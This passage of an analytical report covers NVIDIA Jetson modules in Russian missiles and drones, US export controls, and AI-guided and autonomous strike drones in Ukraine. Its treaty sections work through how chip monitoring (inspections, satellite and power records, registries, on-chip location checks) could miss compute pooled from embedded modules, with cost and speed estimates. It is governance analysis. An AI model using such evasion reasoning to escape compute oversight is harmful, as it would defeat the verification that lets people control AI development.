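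Every chip in the table above is faster than 8 TOPS, but so are many processors in ordinary phones and laptops, and the controls are correspondingly light. According to ArentFox Schiff, 3A991.p is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which mainly affect trade with a few countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also made 3A991.p and 4A994.l products eligible for a license exception for consumer communication devices.

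NVIDIA runs an online tool where buyers can look up a product's export classification. It provides the results for information only and makes the user responsible for following the law, so a reseller in another country must work out whether a sale needs a license.

For most civilian sales it does not. The restrictions that remain concern the destination, the buyer and the purpose:

- Embargoes cover nearly all trade with a few countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.
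- Since 2022 the United States has required licenses for Russia even for the lightest classes on its control list, and it generally refuses them.
- Sellers need a license to supply companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that it considers a risk.
- Rules on military end users require licenses for many lightly controlled electronic products if the seller knows that they are for the armed forces of China and certain other countries, or for companies that support those forces.

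Legally, an American distributor may sell an Orin Nano to a Chinese maker of farm drones but not to a Chinese missile factory. The restriction depends on what the seller knows about the customer. US law treats willful blindness as knowledge, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs, but an order for twenty boards from a small trading company may not contain any.

### The Jetson in the S-71M missile

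On August 12, 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence service, announced that it had identified a Jetson Orin module in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. The agency wrote in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, but it did not describe any software.

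HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the part from its markings as a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory, a faster relative of the Orin Nano. Its advertised speed is 157 TOPS. The TPP is 1,256 if that is a dense 8-bit figure, or about 630 if it is sparse, as NVIDIA's headline figures usually are. Both values are below the lowest threshold in 3A090.

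HotHardware also reports that military analysts infer the module processes camera images to detect targets and adjust the missile's course until impact. That is plausible, since an Orin NX has more than enough computing power for this. But the article connects the module to a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01, that Ukrainian intelligence lists among the parts of a different weapon, the jet-powered Geran-4 drone. The find establishes that Russia put an AI-capable computer in the missile, but it is weaker evidence of what the computer did there.

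According to HotHardware, markings that Ukrainian intelligence cataloged indicate that a factory packaged the processor in October 2025, so Russia could not have stockpiled it before the restrictions of 2022. The processor also moved quickly for a part that cannot lawfully go to Russia's arms industry. In about ten months at most, it was mounted on a module, sold, taken to Russia, built into a missile, used and recovered by Ukraine.

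NVIDIA replied that Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, that it does not design them for military purposes, and that they are not available in Russia. It said that many resellers offer used modules and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". It also said it would act if it found a customer violating export controls.

The reply is reasonable, but the packaging date makes a long second-hand history less likely. The module could still have been used, or it could have been new and passed through intermediaries. No public evidence shows which, or whether NVIDIA's own distributors had any reason to be suspicious.

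Such a sale is hard to trace mainly because it is so ordinary. Online shops sell the boards individually, and a missile needs only one. At $399 for an Orin Nano kit, computers for a thousand missiles would cost about $400,000, less than many universities and robot makers might spend. A buyer can split that order among many shops in several countries, and each shop would see an ordinary sale. Data-center chips are much easier to trace, yet the bureau conceded in January 2025 that its controls had not entirely prevented their diversion to China.

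HotHardware attributes part of the difficulty to US rules that usually don't restrict edge hardware. That is true for most destinations, but sending this module to a Russian missile maker was already illegal, so a lower TPP threshold would only have prohibited it a second time. A lower threshold might have helped indirectly by requiring licenses for exports to the countries where intermediaries operate, but exports to all other buyers in those countries would have needed licenses too.

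### Chips designed in China

Russia, or any other state that the United States wants to deny these modules, could also buy them from a Chinese company. China's own forces do not need to import a chip with a TPP of 176.

US jurisdiction can extend to products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The bureau has used this to pressure chip factories, or foundries, outside China that make chips for Chinese designers. Its January 2025 rule addresses the problem that a foundry may not know what it is making. A customer can misstate a chip's performance, a contract may bar the foundry from analyzing the design, and another company may later combine several pieces of silicon into one faster product.

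The rule therefore presumes that a chip made with an advanced process (16 or 14 nanometers and below, or with non-planar transistors) is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The foundry can overcome this presumption if, for example, a designer that the bureau has approved or authorized attests to the chip's performance, or the company that packages the chip confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The bureau chose the manufacturing process and transistor count because a foundry and a packager can check them without trusting the customer.

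In November 2026 the bureau reduced these options for designers that are based in, or have owners in, countries that need a license for advanced chips. A Chinese designer's small drone processor may now be harder to get made at a foreign foundry than an American robot chip that is twenty times as fast. The presumption was aimed at concealed data-center chips, but it could be the strictest US control on embedded ones.

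However, it applies only to foundries and packaging companies, and it doesn't cover chips made with older processes. It also depends on companies wanting access to American technology and the American market. A factory in China that sells to a Chinese drone maker has much less to lose, regardless of how US law treats the equipment it uses. In its January 2025 rule, the bureau judged that exceeding the thresholds it had set in 2022 was extremely challenging without US technology, but that judgment concerned chips near the top of the market. Huawei was already selling its 22-TOPS module, which is fast enough for basic vision, in 2021.

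### Would tighter controls work?

The best argument for tighter controls is that Russia evidently still wants these parts. Ukrainian intelligence published data on 35 foreign electronic components in the same August update, and concluded from two years of such records that Russia cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own. Controls can be worth having even if some parts get through, because an arms manufacturer that has to buy through intermediaries pays more, waits longer, gets less technical support, and may have to redesign a weapon when a supply stops.

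The simplest change would be to lower the TPP threshold and drop the exemption for chips outside data centers. The threshold would have to be 264 or less to include the Orin Nano. Microsoft requires laptops with its Copilot+ label to have an AI processor of at least 40 TOPS, which is a TPP of 320 at 8 bits. The new rule would therefore also apply to mass-market laptops, along with many cars, cameras and industrial robots.

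Licensing at that scale would overwhelm the present system. The bureau expected its January 2026 change to bring in only 100 more applications a year. It estimates that each one takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, so even 100,000 would take exporters about 50,000 hours, which is tolerable across a whole industry. Reviewing them would be the problem, because officials would have to find the few suspicious buyers among tens of thousands of legitimate ones. In comments on the 2022 rules, companies complained that smaller firms might give up lawful sales for fear of breaking rules they did not understand.

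Checks on distributors look more promising. The government could require them to record serial numbers and verify the identity of anyone who buys modules in quantity. Ukraine's specialists can evidently read the markings on a module from a destroyed missile, and with such records investigators might trace it at least to its first buyer. These checks would do little about used boards or purchases of two or three at a time. They would make it riskier to supply a weapons production line month after month, with little effect on a student buying one board.

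American companies would also lose sales, and the military benefit might be temporary. A member of Congress relayed to the bureau a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap that the 2022 rules created. The bureau answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls. The warning is more persuasive for drone modules than for data-center chips, since Chinese substitutes for the modules are already adequate for basic vision. To switch, engineers who have built their software with NVIDIA's tools would still have to adapt it to another chip and retest it.

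Ukraine's finding that Russia depends on foreign components does not show how long that delay would last, because "foreign" covers Chinese modules as well as American ones. The Honpho camera in the Geran-4 suggests that Russian manufacturers are willing to use Chinese parts.

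## What would inspectors under an AI agreement count?

Unlike US export rules, which apply to individual chips, the main proposals for verifying an AI agreement apply to groups of chips. Inspectors would count a group only if its combined computing power matched that of many data-center chips. The lowest threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 960 Orin Nano modules. A drone in the field would fall far below it, and most of the proposals intentionally exclude small hardware. One draft treaty, however, defines a group of chips so broadly that a drone depot could qualify as a data center.

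### How large a group has to be

Baker and colleagues set the highest threshold. Their methods cover the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They point out that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a verifier concerned with tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. Small violations are also hard to detect because they can fall within the margins of error of sampling and power readings. They think states could use these methods to verify limits on specialized military models, among other rules, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

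A large drone fleet would meet this test's requirement for computing capacity but not its requirement for use. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organization controls them, and a million drones with one Orin Nano each would have the peak speed of nearly 17,000 H100s. If every drone made one half-hour flight with its module at full speed, the fleet would provide about 8,300 H100-hours. Two thousand H100s running for two months provide 2.9 million H100-hours. To match that, each drone would have to make about 350 flights, which is impossible for drones that explode on their targets.

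*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that safety tests used the right model. Like US export controls, inspections would exclude chips that don't qualify as AI chips, and perhaps also sites with only a few AI chips. Excluding small sites is riskier, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A site with 5,000 H100s has the same peak speed as 300,000 Orin Nanos.

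*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early overview, describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. It leaves the detection of forbidden deployment to later research, and mentions nuclear systems and military research as areas where states might want to forbid AI. The ten methods are not meant to detect a drone running a lawfully trained model.

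Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are but proposes no threshold. Inspectors could visit sites today, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips that count operations, still require years of research. Ansari also warns that security features that work in data centers may fail in embedded devices, where researchers keep finding flaws.

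The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance team. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. States would have to move every group of chips above the threshold into facilities that inspectors monitor. MIRI kept the figure in its May 2026 summary, which compares such a group to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

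Scher and colleagues chose 16 for several reasons:

- Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would require states to report a training run. They need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it would ban training.
- Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the line by accident.
- Smaller groups are harder to find. The team expects inspectors to find 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100.

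### When a drone depot counts as a data center

The draft treaty treats chips as one group if they are "physically co-located", even if no cable connects them. Its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, the neural processors found in many small devices, and other hardware that an owner could repurpose for AI. An Orin Nano module has a TPP of 264, exactly one-sixtieth of an H100-equivalent. On a literal reading, a depot storing 961 drones with one such module each would exceed the threshold.

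No army at war would accept the rules that would then apply. The army would have to declare the depot and admit inspectors. Except in emergencies, it would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any drones and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move.

Scher and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this. All their examples of covered groups are data-center machines. In their notes they say that the treaty's definition of AI should exclude obviously safe systems such as image recognition, and a drone's object detector is roughly that. They also expect inspectors to recognize AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, which Jetson modules lack. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. The annex would have to address laptops as well as drones, since about 800 laptops with 40-TOPS neural processors would also exceed the threshold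 if they were stored in the same warehouse.

### Detection methods at a data center and at a depot

If the annex did include drone modules, inspectors would need a way to find and count them. The methods they would use for data centers depend on features that drones do not have.

**Site inspection.** Inspectors usually visit a site because other evidence made them suspicious. Inside a data center, the server racks and cooling equipment make its purpose obvious. Inspectors can then count the chips, compare serial numbers with the state's declaration, and read activity logs if the chips keep them. At a drone factory, they would see assembly benches and crates. They could open some drones and find a small computer in each, but drones normally contain one, and there would be no log of its work. Inspectors under the New START nuclear treaty made 18 visits a year, and an army may keep drones in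 far more places than that.

**Satellite and heat imagery.** Satellites can see a large data center's substation and cooling units, and their infrared cameras can pick up its waste heat even if the building looks like something else. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could still put the site underground or pump the heat into a lake. Modules in a depot are normally switched off and give off no heat. A factory that tested 100 of them at once would add 2.5 kilowatts of heat, about the power of an electric kettle.

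**Power records.** One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so thousands of them stand out in a utility's records. An analyst can roughly estimate from a site's energy use how many operations its chips could have performed, and send inspectors if the owner cannot explain the consumption. Scher and colleagues suggest checking places such as aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data center. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That daily amount would power a 25-watt module for 288,000 half-hour flights. At a depot, most of the electricity would charge batteries for the motors, and the records could not show how much of it the computers later used.

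**Chip registries.** The maker gives each chip an identity number, and sellers record every transfer. Inspectors compare the number of chips each buyer has received with the number they find, and a shortfall suggests a hidden cluster. This works for accelerators because few companies make them and each one costs about $30,000. The records would become unreliable for chips in weapons. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip still counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, which nobody can do for a module that blew up over a battlefield. After a year of war, a registry might list hundreds of thousands of missing modules, and inspectors could not tell the destroyed ones from any that the army had diverted.

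**On-chip location checks.** A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be, and replies to several servers narrow down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that the H100 already has secure hardware that could do the signing. But the chip has to be switched on and connected, which it isn't in a stored drone, and a drone in combat would give away its position by answering. Even when the check worked, it would tell inspectors little, because a drone has no set location to check the result against.

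Customs records might work slightly better, since they would show a sudden rise in module imports. But a growing farm-drone industry would cause the same rise.

### Could embedded modules form a hidden data center?

A state that can buy drone modules freely might try to wire them together into a data center that inspectors would not count. On paper, a million Orin Nanos would make a large one:

- 1,000,000 × 264 = 264 million TPP
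- 264 million ÷ 15,840 ≈ 16,700 H100-equivalents

At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 16,700 H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours. The table compares the hardware at the treaty's threshold.

| | Orin Nano | Jetson Thor | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 264 | 4,140 | 15,840 |
| Chips per H100-equivalent | 60 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Chips in 16 H100-equivalents | 960 | 61 | 16 |
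| Their total memory | 7.7 TB | 7.8 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Their total power draw | 24 kW | 8 kW | 11 kW |
| Network speed of each chip | 1 gigabit/s | 100 gigabits/s | 7,200 gigabits/s within a server |

The Orin Nanos have six times as much memory as the H100s they match, but each module has only 8 GB. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store each weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. One module could therefore hold at most half a billion parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 2,000 modules. If the model had 100 layers, each layer would take up at least 20 modules.

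Those 20 modules would have to exchange intermediate results several times for every passage of text. By a rough estimate, the exchanges would take at least ten times as long as the calculations over gigabit Ethernet.

The second loss is that most modules would be idle at any time. The million modules would hold 500 copies of the model, which would share each batch of training text. If a batch has 4 million tokens, a fairly common size, each copy gets 8,000, or four passages of 2,000 tokens. A passage goes through the 100 layers in order, so only about four layers of each copy would be busy at any time. Together, the two losses would leave the pool training at about the speed of 70 H100s. Larger batches might raise this to several hundred, but each operation would then contribute less to training.

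Even this assumes a network with a million ports, no congestion and no breakdowns. If each module lasted five years on average, one would fail about every two and a half minutes.

At $399 each, the kits would cost about $400 million. Seventy H100s cost roughly $2 million, so a government willing to cheat would do better to smuggle accelerators. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

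Running a trained model is easier than training one, since modules in a chain only have to pass on a small result for each token. Scher and colleagues note that chips whose connections are too slow for efficient training can still do inference. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits just fits on 63 Orin Nanos, and a working chain would need somewhat more. If the model used a twentieth of its weights for each token, a user would get about four tokens a second, and a 10,000-token answer would take about 40 minutes. The pool could work on many answers at once, so its total output might be considerable, but it would suit background work better than urgent tasks.

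The modules would also have to be removed from the drones, which are scattered across depots and front-line units, usually switched off, and connected by radio or not at all. On racks in one building, the modules could work together, but at full speed they would draw 25 megawatts, more than twice as much as the H100s whose rated performance they match. The building would need a substation and cooling equipment, which analysts look for in satellite images.

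A pool of modules small enough to escape satellite detection would offer little advantage. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, so no one would have a reason to build a slower substitute from 960 modules.

### Larger modules

Thor robot modules are a more serious problem. A single one has enough memory to train a model of about 8 billion parameters, and its network connections are 100 times as fast as an Orin Nano's.

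A thousand Thors have the same rated computing power as 261 H100s and draw 130 kilowatts. Satellites and power records are of little use for detecting computing on that scale. A robot maker could plausibly order a thousand modules, and a state could divert them without building anything that looked like a data center.

The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. At the efficiency its authors assume for H100s, the thousand Thors would reach it in four and a half days. If slow connections cut their speed by nine-tenths, they would need about six weeks, and reaching 10²⁴ at that speed would take more than a year. A hidden pool of Thors is therefore a more plausible way to improve an existing model than to train a large new one.

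Slow connections may also matter less in future. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Such methods generally let each site work alone for a while before comparing results with the others, so each site needs enough memory for its own copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 GB. Two Thors could hold that, but it would take 20 Orin Nanos, which would have to communicate constantly. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty would restrict research on distributed training.

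The annex could deal with Thor by counting only chips above a minimum TPP. A minimum of 1,600, the lowest figure in the US export rule for AI chips, would include Thor but exclude the Orin Nano, the AGX Orin and ordinary laptops. States would then have to monitor sales of Thor in quantity, since under the treaty they are meant to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, or four modules. But 62 military robots with one Thor each would count as a data center if they shared a garage. The annex would need an exception for modules installed in vehicles, and inspectors would need a way to check that the modules stayed there.

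### Which gaps are deliberate?

Baker and colleagues see their exclusion of small-scale computing partly as an advantage, because a narrow scope limits how far governments can intrude. Scher and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their timetable for registering clusters starts with the largest on the first day, reaches groups of 16 in the second year, and lists a single H100 as "never".

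These arguments are about households, hobbyists and laboratories. They do not explain why drones should be exempt, because an army depot has no comparable claim to privacy. The practical arguments apply better, since small amounts of computing are hard to measure and the modules are too numerous to track. Weapons thus seem to be excluded as a side effect of the deliberate decision to exclude small chips. Baker and colleagues at least noticed this, since they mention narrow military uses. The draft treaty makes the opposite mistake, because a rule meant for server rooms would also cover weapons that its drafters apparently had not considered.

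Some protection might not require inspecting small hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in data-center chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between them, might show that a frontier model's weights never leave the data center in a usable form. Only monitored chips could decrypt the weights. This could keep a declared model out of a missile, but not one that the state had hidden from the start.

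The case for ignoring small hardware also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, states would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 within three years to keep the same control over what developers can train. Three Thors or 36 Orin Nanos would exceed that. The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods to prevent such gains. Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to last indefinitely, and would use the time that verification provides to prepare defenses.

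## What has onboard AI changed in combat?

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the best-documented effect of onboard AI is that small drones hit pilot-chosen targets more often. One estimate puts the success rate at 70 to 80 percent with AI guidance and 10 to 20 percent without it. Drones that choose their own targets are newer and much rarer. In July 2026, a Russian drone that Ukrainian investigators say was of this kind flew into a building instead of its target and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, or from companies that sell the equipment.

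### Who chooses the target?

News reports often use "autonomous" both for terminal guidance, where a person picks the target and software steers the weapon into it, and for autonomous target selection, where software picks the specific object and nobody confirms the choice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any unmanned vehicle that can steer itself part of the way.

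The VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, provides terminal guidance. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies to the area by video, finds a target and switches on the lock. From that point the software flies the drone into the target, at speeds of up to 80 kilometers an hour if the target is moving. If the video link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone toward a weaker part of a tank.

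The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its software guides a drone after the switch. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, a second controls the drone's flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

A third Ukrainian product, ZIR, also finds targets. Its maker says the software recognizes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, locks on from 1 kilometer away and can operate on its own up to 3 kilometers away. The same camera and computer can be used for terminal guidance, where a pilot approves what the software has found, or for autonomous target selection, where the drone attacks without waiting for approval. The company told CSIS that it is working toward drones that search a zone and attack what they find.

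Some cases are hard to classify because people can choose a target more or less precisely. A planner may send a drone to a particular gas station and leave it to find the fuel tanks. One could say that the drone chose its target, or that it chose where to hit a target people had chosen. Under the definition used here, this is autonomous selection because the software decides which object to strike.

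### How much terminal guidance helps

Pilots of small attack drones miss mainly because they lose control of the drone or see the target's movements too late. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio within 200 to 300 meters, so the link fails during the final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can delay the picture by two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour moves 33 to 50 meters. A drone that locks onto its target from a kilometer away no longer needs the link by the time it reaches the jammer.

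CSIS gives the following success rates. The last column follows from them by simple division.

| | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control, typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Radio control, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| With onboard guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The rate for skilled pilots comes from Ukrainian frontline operators, who put the ordinary rate slightly lower, at 10 to 15 percent. CSIS also writes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true only if the unguided rate is near 20 percent. For a highly skilled pilot, guidance would raise the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

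These figures are estimates from interviews, some with people who sell guidance systems, and no one appears to have measured them in a controlled trial. A pilot can lock on only after finding a target, so the comparison is unfair to unguided drones if the 70 to 80 percent leaves out drones that crashed or got lost before that point. "Success" is also a loose term, because operators expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", and a hit that close may disable a tank without destroying it.

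Guidance modules are cheap enough to be worth buying even if claims about their effectiveness are greatly exaggerated. The founder of The Fourth Law put the price at $50 to $100, including a camera. Suppose a drone costs $500 without guidance and succeeds 15 percent of the time, so each success costs about $3,300. If a $100 module raised the success rate to 75 percent, each success would cost $800. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the rate to only 18 percent.

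The module cannot contain a Jetson at that price, since even the entry-level Orin Nano kit costs $399. Ukrainian autonomy software often runs on off-the-shelf microcomputers such as the Raspberry Pi, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *Ukranian Drones*. Tighter controls on NVIDIA's modules would therefore have little effect on this kind of terminal guidance.

Guidance also lets soldiers fly drones with less training. According to CSIS, they learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while manual piloting takes many hours of practice. For an army short of people, the shorter training may matter as much as the better hit rate.

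### How many drones carry AI?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS, or about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The 10,000 figure covers only official orders, so it leaves out AI modules that units or volunteers bought themselves, and it doesn't show how many of the drones were flown.

The share has almost certainly grown since. The Fourth Law says its module was in serial production with dozens of drone makers by late 2024. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of New York Times reporting, describes growing use over the previous year of drones that complete the last part of an attack without a pilot, including the Bumblebee. Neither source gives a total, and dozens of manufacturers could account for a few thousand modules or several hundred thousand.

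Numbers for reconnaissance drones are more reliable because the makers count what they ship. The German company Quantum Systems has more than 500 Vector drones in Ukraine, each with a Jetson Orin that processes images on board. The American company Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones there, which detect and track vehicles for a human operator. Neither type carries out strikes itself.

### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

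The Molniya is a small, cheap, fixed-wing Russian attack drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, April 2026) reports that civilian engineers and volunteers developed it, and that the state paid for mass production once it had worked in battle. Remote pilots fly most Molniyas, but Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing a version that flies without one over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026.

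Ukrainian units first shot down Russian AI-equipped Molniya drones in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article names the brand of interceptor drone the units used, so it may draw partly on the manufacturer's publicity. On July 3, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that the new drones were arriving in large numbers and might escape the usual early warning. Many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, which these drones did not send.

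On July 6, a group of about six drones flew toward the city. Operators had programmed one to fly to a particular gas station and left its software to choose the exact target. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

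The New York Times published the findings on August 24, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this strike and others. According to ZN.ua's Ukrainian summary, *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, the drones had NVIDIA modules and no antennas, which first led air defense commanders to suspect that they were autonomous. Further investigation supported the suspicion.

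The most important evidence was inside the Jetson Orin modules, which the Russians had not encrypted. Investigators found two kinds of material:

- stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to navigate
- code that listed the categories of object the software was trained to recognize and attack

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They do not alone show that it chose its own target, since a planner could have marked an exact point on the stored images before takeoff. The list of object categories makes that much less likely, because a drone flying to a fixed point would not need such a list.

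The evidence about the fatal drone itself is weaker. Officials showed reporters two other Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Summaries of the investigation also differ about which modules the experts read. Meduza refers to the one in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes modules from other Russian drones. The claim that the drone selected the propane tanks is also partly an inference, because it hit a wall first and its flight could not show which object it had selected.

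NVIDIA looked at the photographs and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin. Nobody outside Ukraine has verified any other part of the account. The many articles about the strike add little confirmation, since nearly all of them retell the Times investigation.

Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim is narrower than many headlines because it covers only Russian drones, civilian victims and documented cases. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with her April report, which says that Russia kept using another autonomous drone, the V2U, "despite resulting civilian casualties". The earlier casualties may have been less well documented, or they may have been injuries rather than deaths.

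Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defense, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike". In this case the machine made the last decision, after people had chosen to attack a gas station in a city. Bystanders would have been in danger even if the software had worked perfectly. The software apparently could not get around a building, which a pilot with a clear picture might have managed. However, one crash doesn't show how often such drones fail, and piloted drones miss most of the time.

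### The V2U and the camera-equipped Shahed

Russia's V2U is a small strike drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 meters and room for 3.5 kilograms of explosives. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203, built around a Jetson Orin. Bondar concluded in April that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, citing the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted drones found enough computing power for AI but none of the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to fly in coordinated groups, recognizing one another by painted markings.

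Militarnyi contradicts part of this by listing a two-way link over the LTE mobile phone network. Both accounts could be true if Russia built more than one version, or if the link sends pictures back without allowing anyone to steer. With a working two-way link, though, an operator might confirm the target, which would make the V2U a case of terminal guidance. The processor is the same either way, so examining the chip alone cannot determine whether an operator confirms the target.

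Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates one interception to October 2025, near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said that Russia used AI-controlled V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. If he is right, another type of drone had already made this kind of attack before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Gas stations are convenient targets for simple recognition software because they are at known, fixed locations and look much alike.

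The Shahed-136 is a much larger Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists recovered a new variant with a camera and a Jetson Orin. Militarnyi says the module compared objects in the camera's view with stored models for "terminal guidance or automatic target selection", so it is unclear whether the drone could select its own targets. Two details make terminal guidance more likely. Frontliner reports that the drone had a radio control system, so a person could have been watching. And in September 2026 Beskrestnov said Shaheds that identify targets by AI were still to come, calling them "a question of time".

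Frontliner says that the Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian drone that appeared in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. The published evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the Molniya. The S-71M missile also contained a Jetson module, but nobody has described its software.

Russian makers evidently prefer American electronics for these weapons. Bondar counted 705 components related to AI in recovered Russian unmanned systems. American companies supplied 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 percent of all the components. Russian makers probably prefer American electronics because of NVIDIA's software and because Russia can still buy the modules easily.

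### Ukrainian tests and a Swedish drone

Ukraine may have used autonomous target selection earlier than Russia. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar about two years before. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without any human decision.

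The claim has one source, who works in the industry, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. CSIS concluded from interviews in roughly the same period that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but it could easily have missed a secret test of ten drones, so both accounts could be true. The evidence for more recent tests is better. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from them.

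In another Ukrainian experiment, people chose the target and software decided only when to strike. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that three drones flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of the strike among themselves.

*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, September 2026) reports that a Swedish startup's attack drone uses a small AI model on a Jetson Orin Nano to pick and bomb targets with no human input or outside communications. The claim is technically plausible, since an Orin Nano can easily run a small object detector. But a report about a company's product is better evidence of what engineers can build than of what works in war.

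| System | Chip | What the software does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | Unnamed | Terminal guidance | Manufacturers' accounts to CSIS |
| The Fourth Law module (Ukraine) | Unnamed, low-cost | Terminal guidance; automatic targeting in testing | Company's account and demonstration to CSIS |
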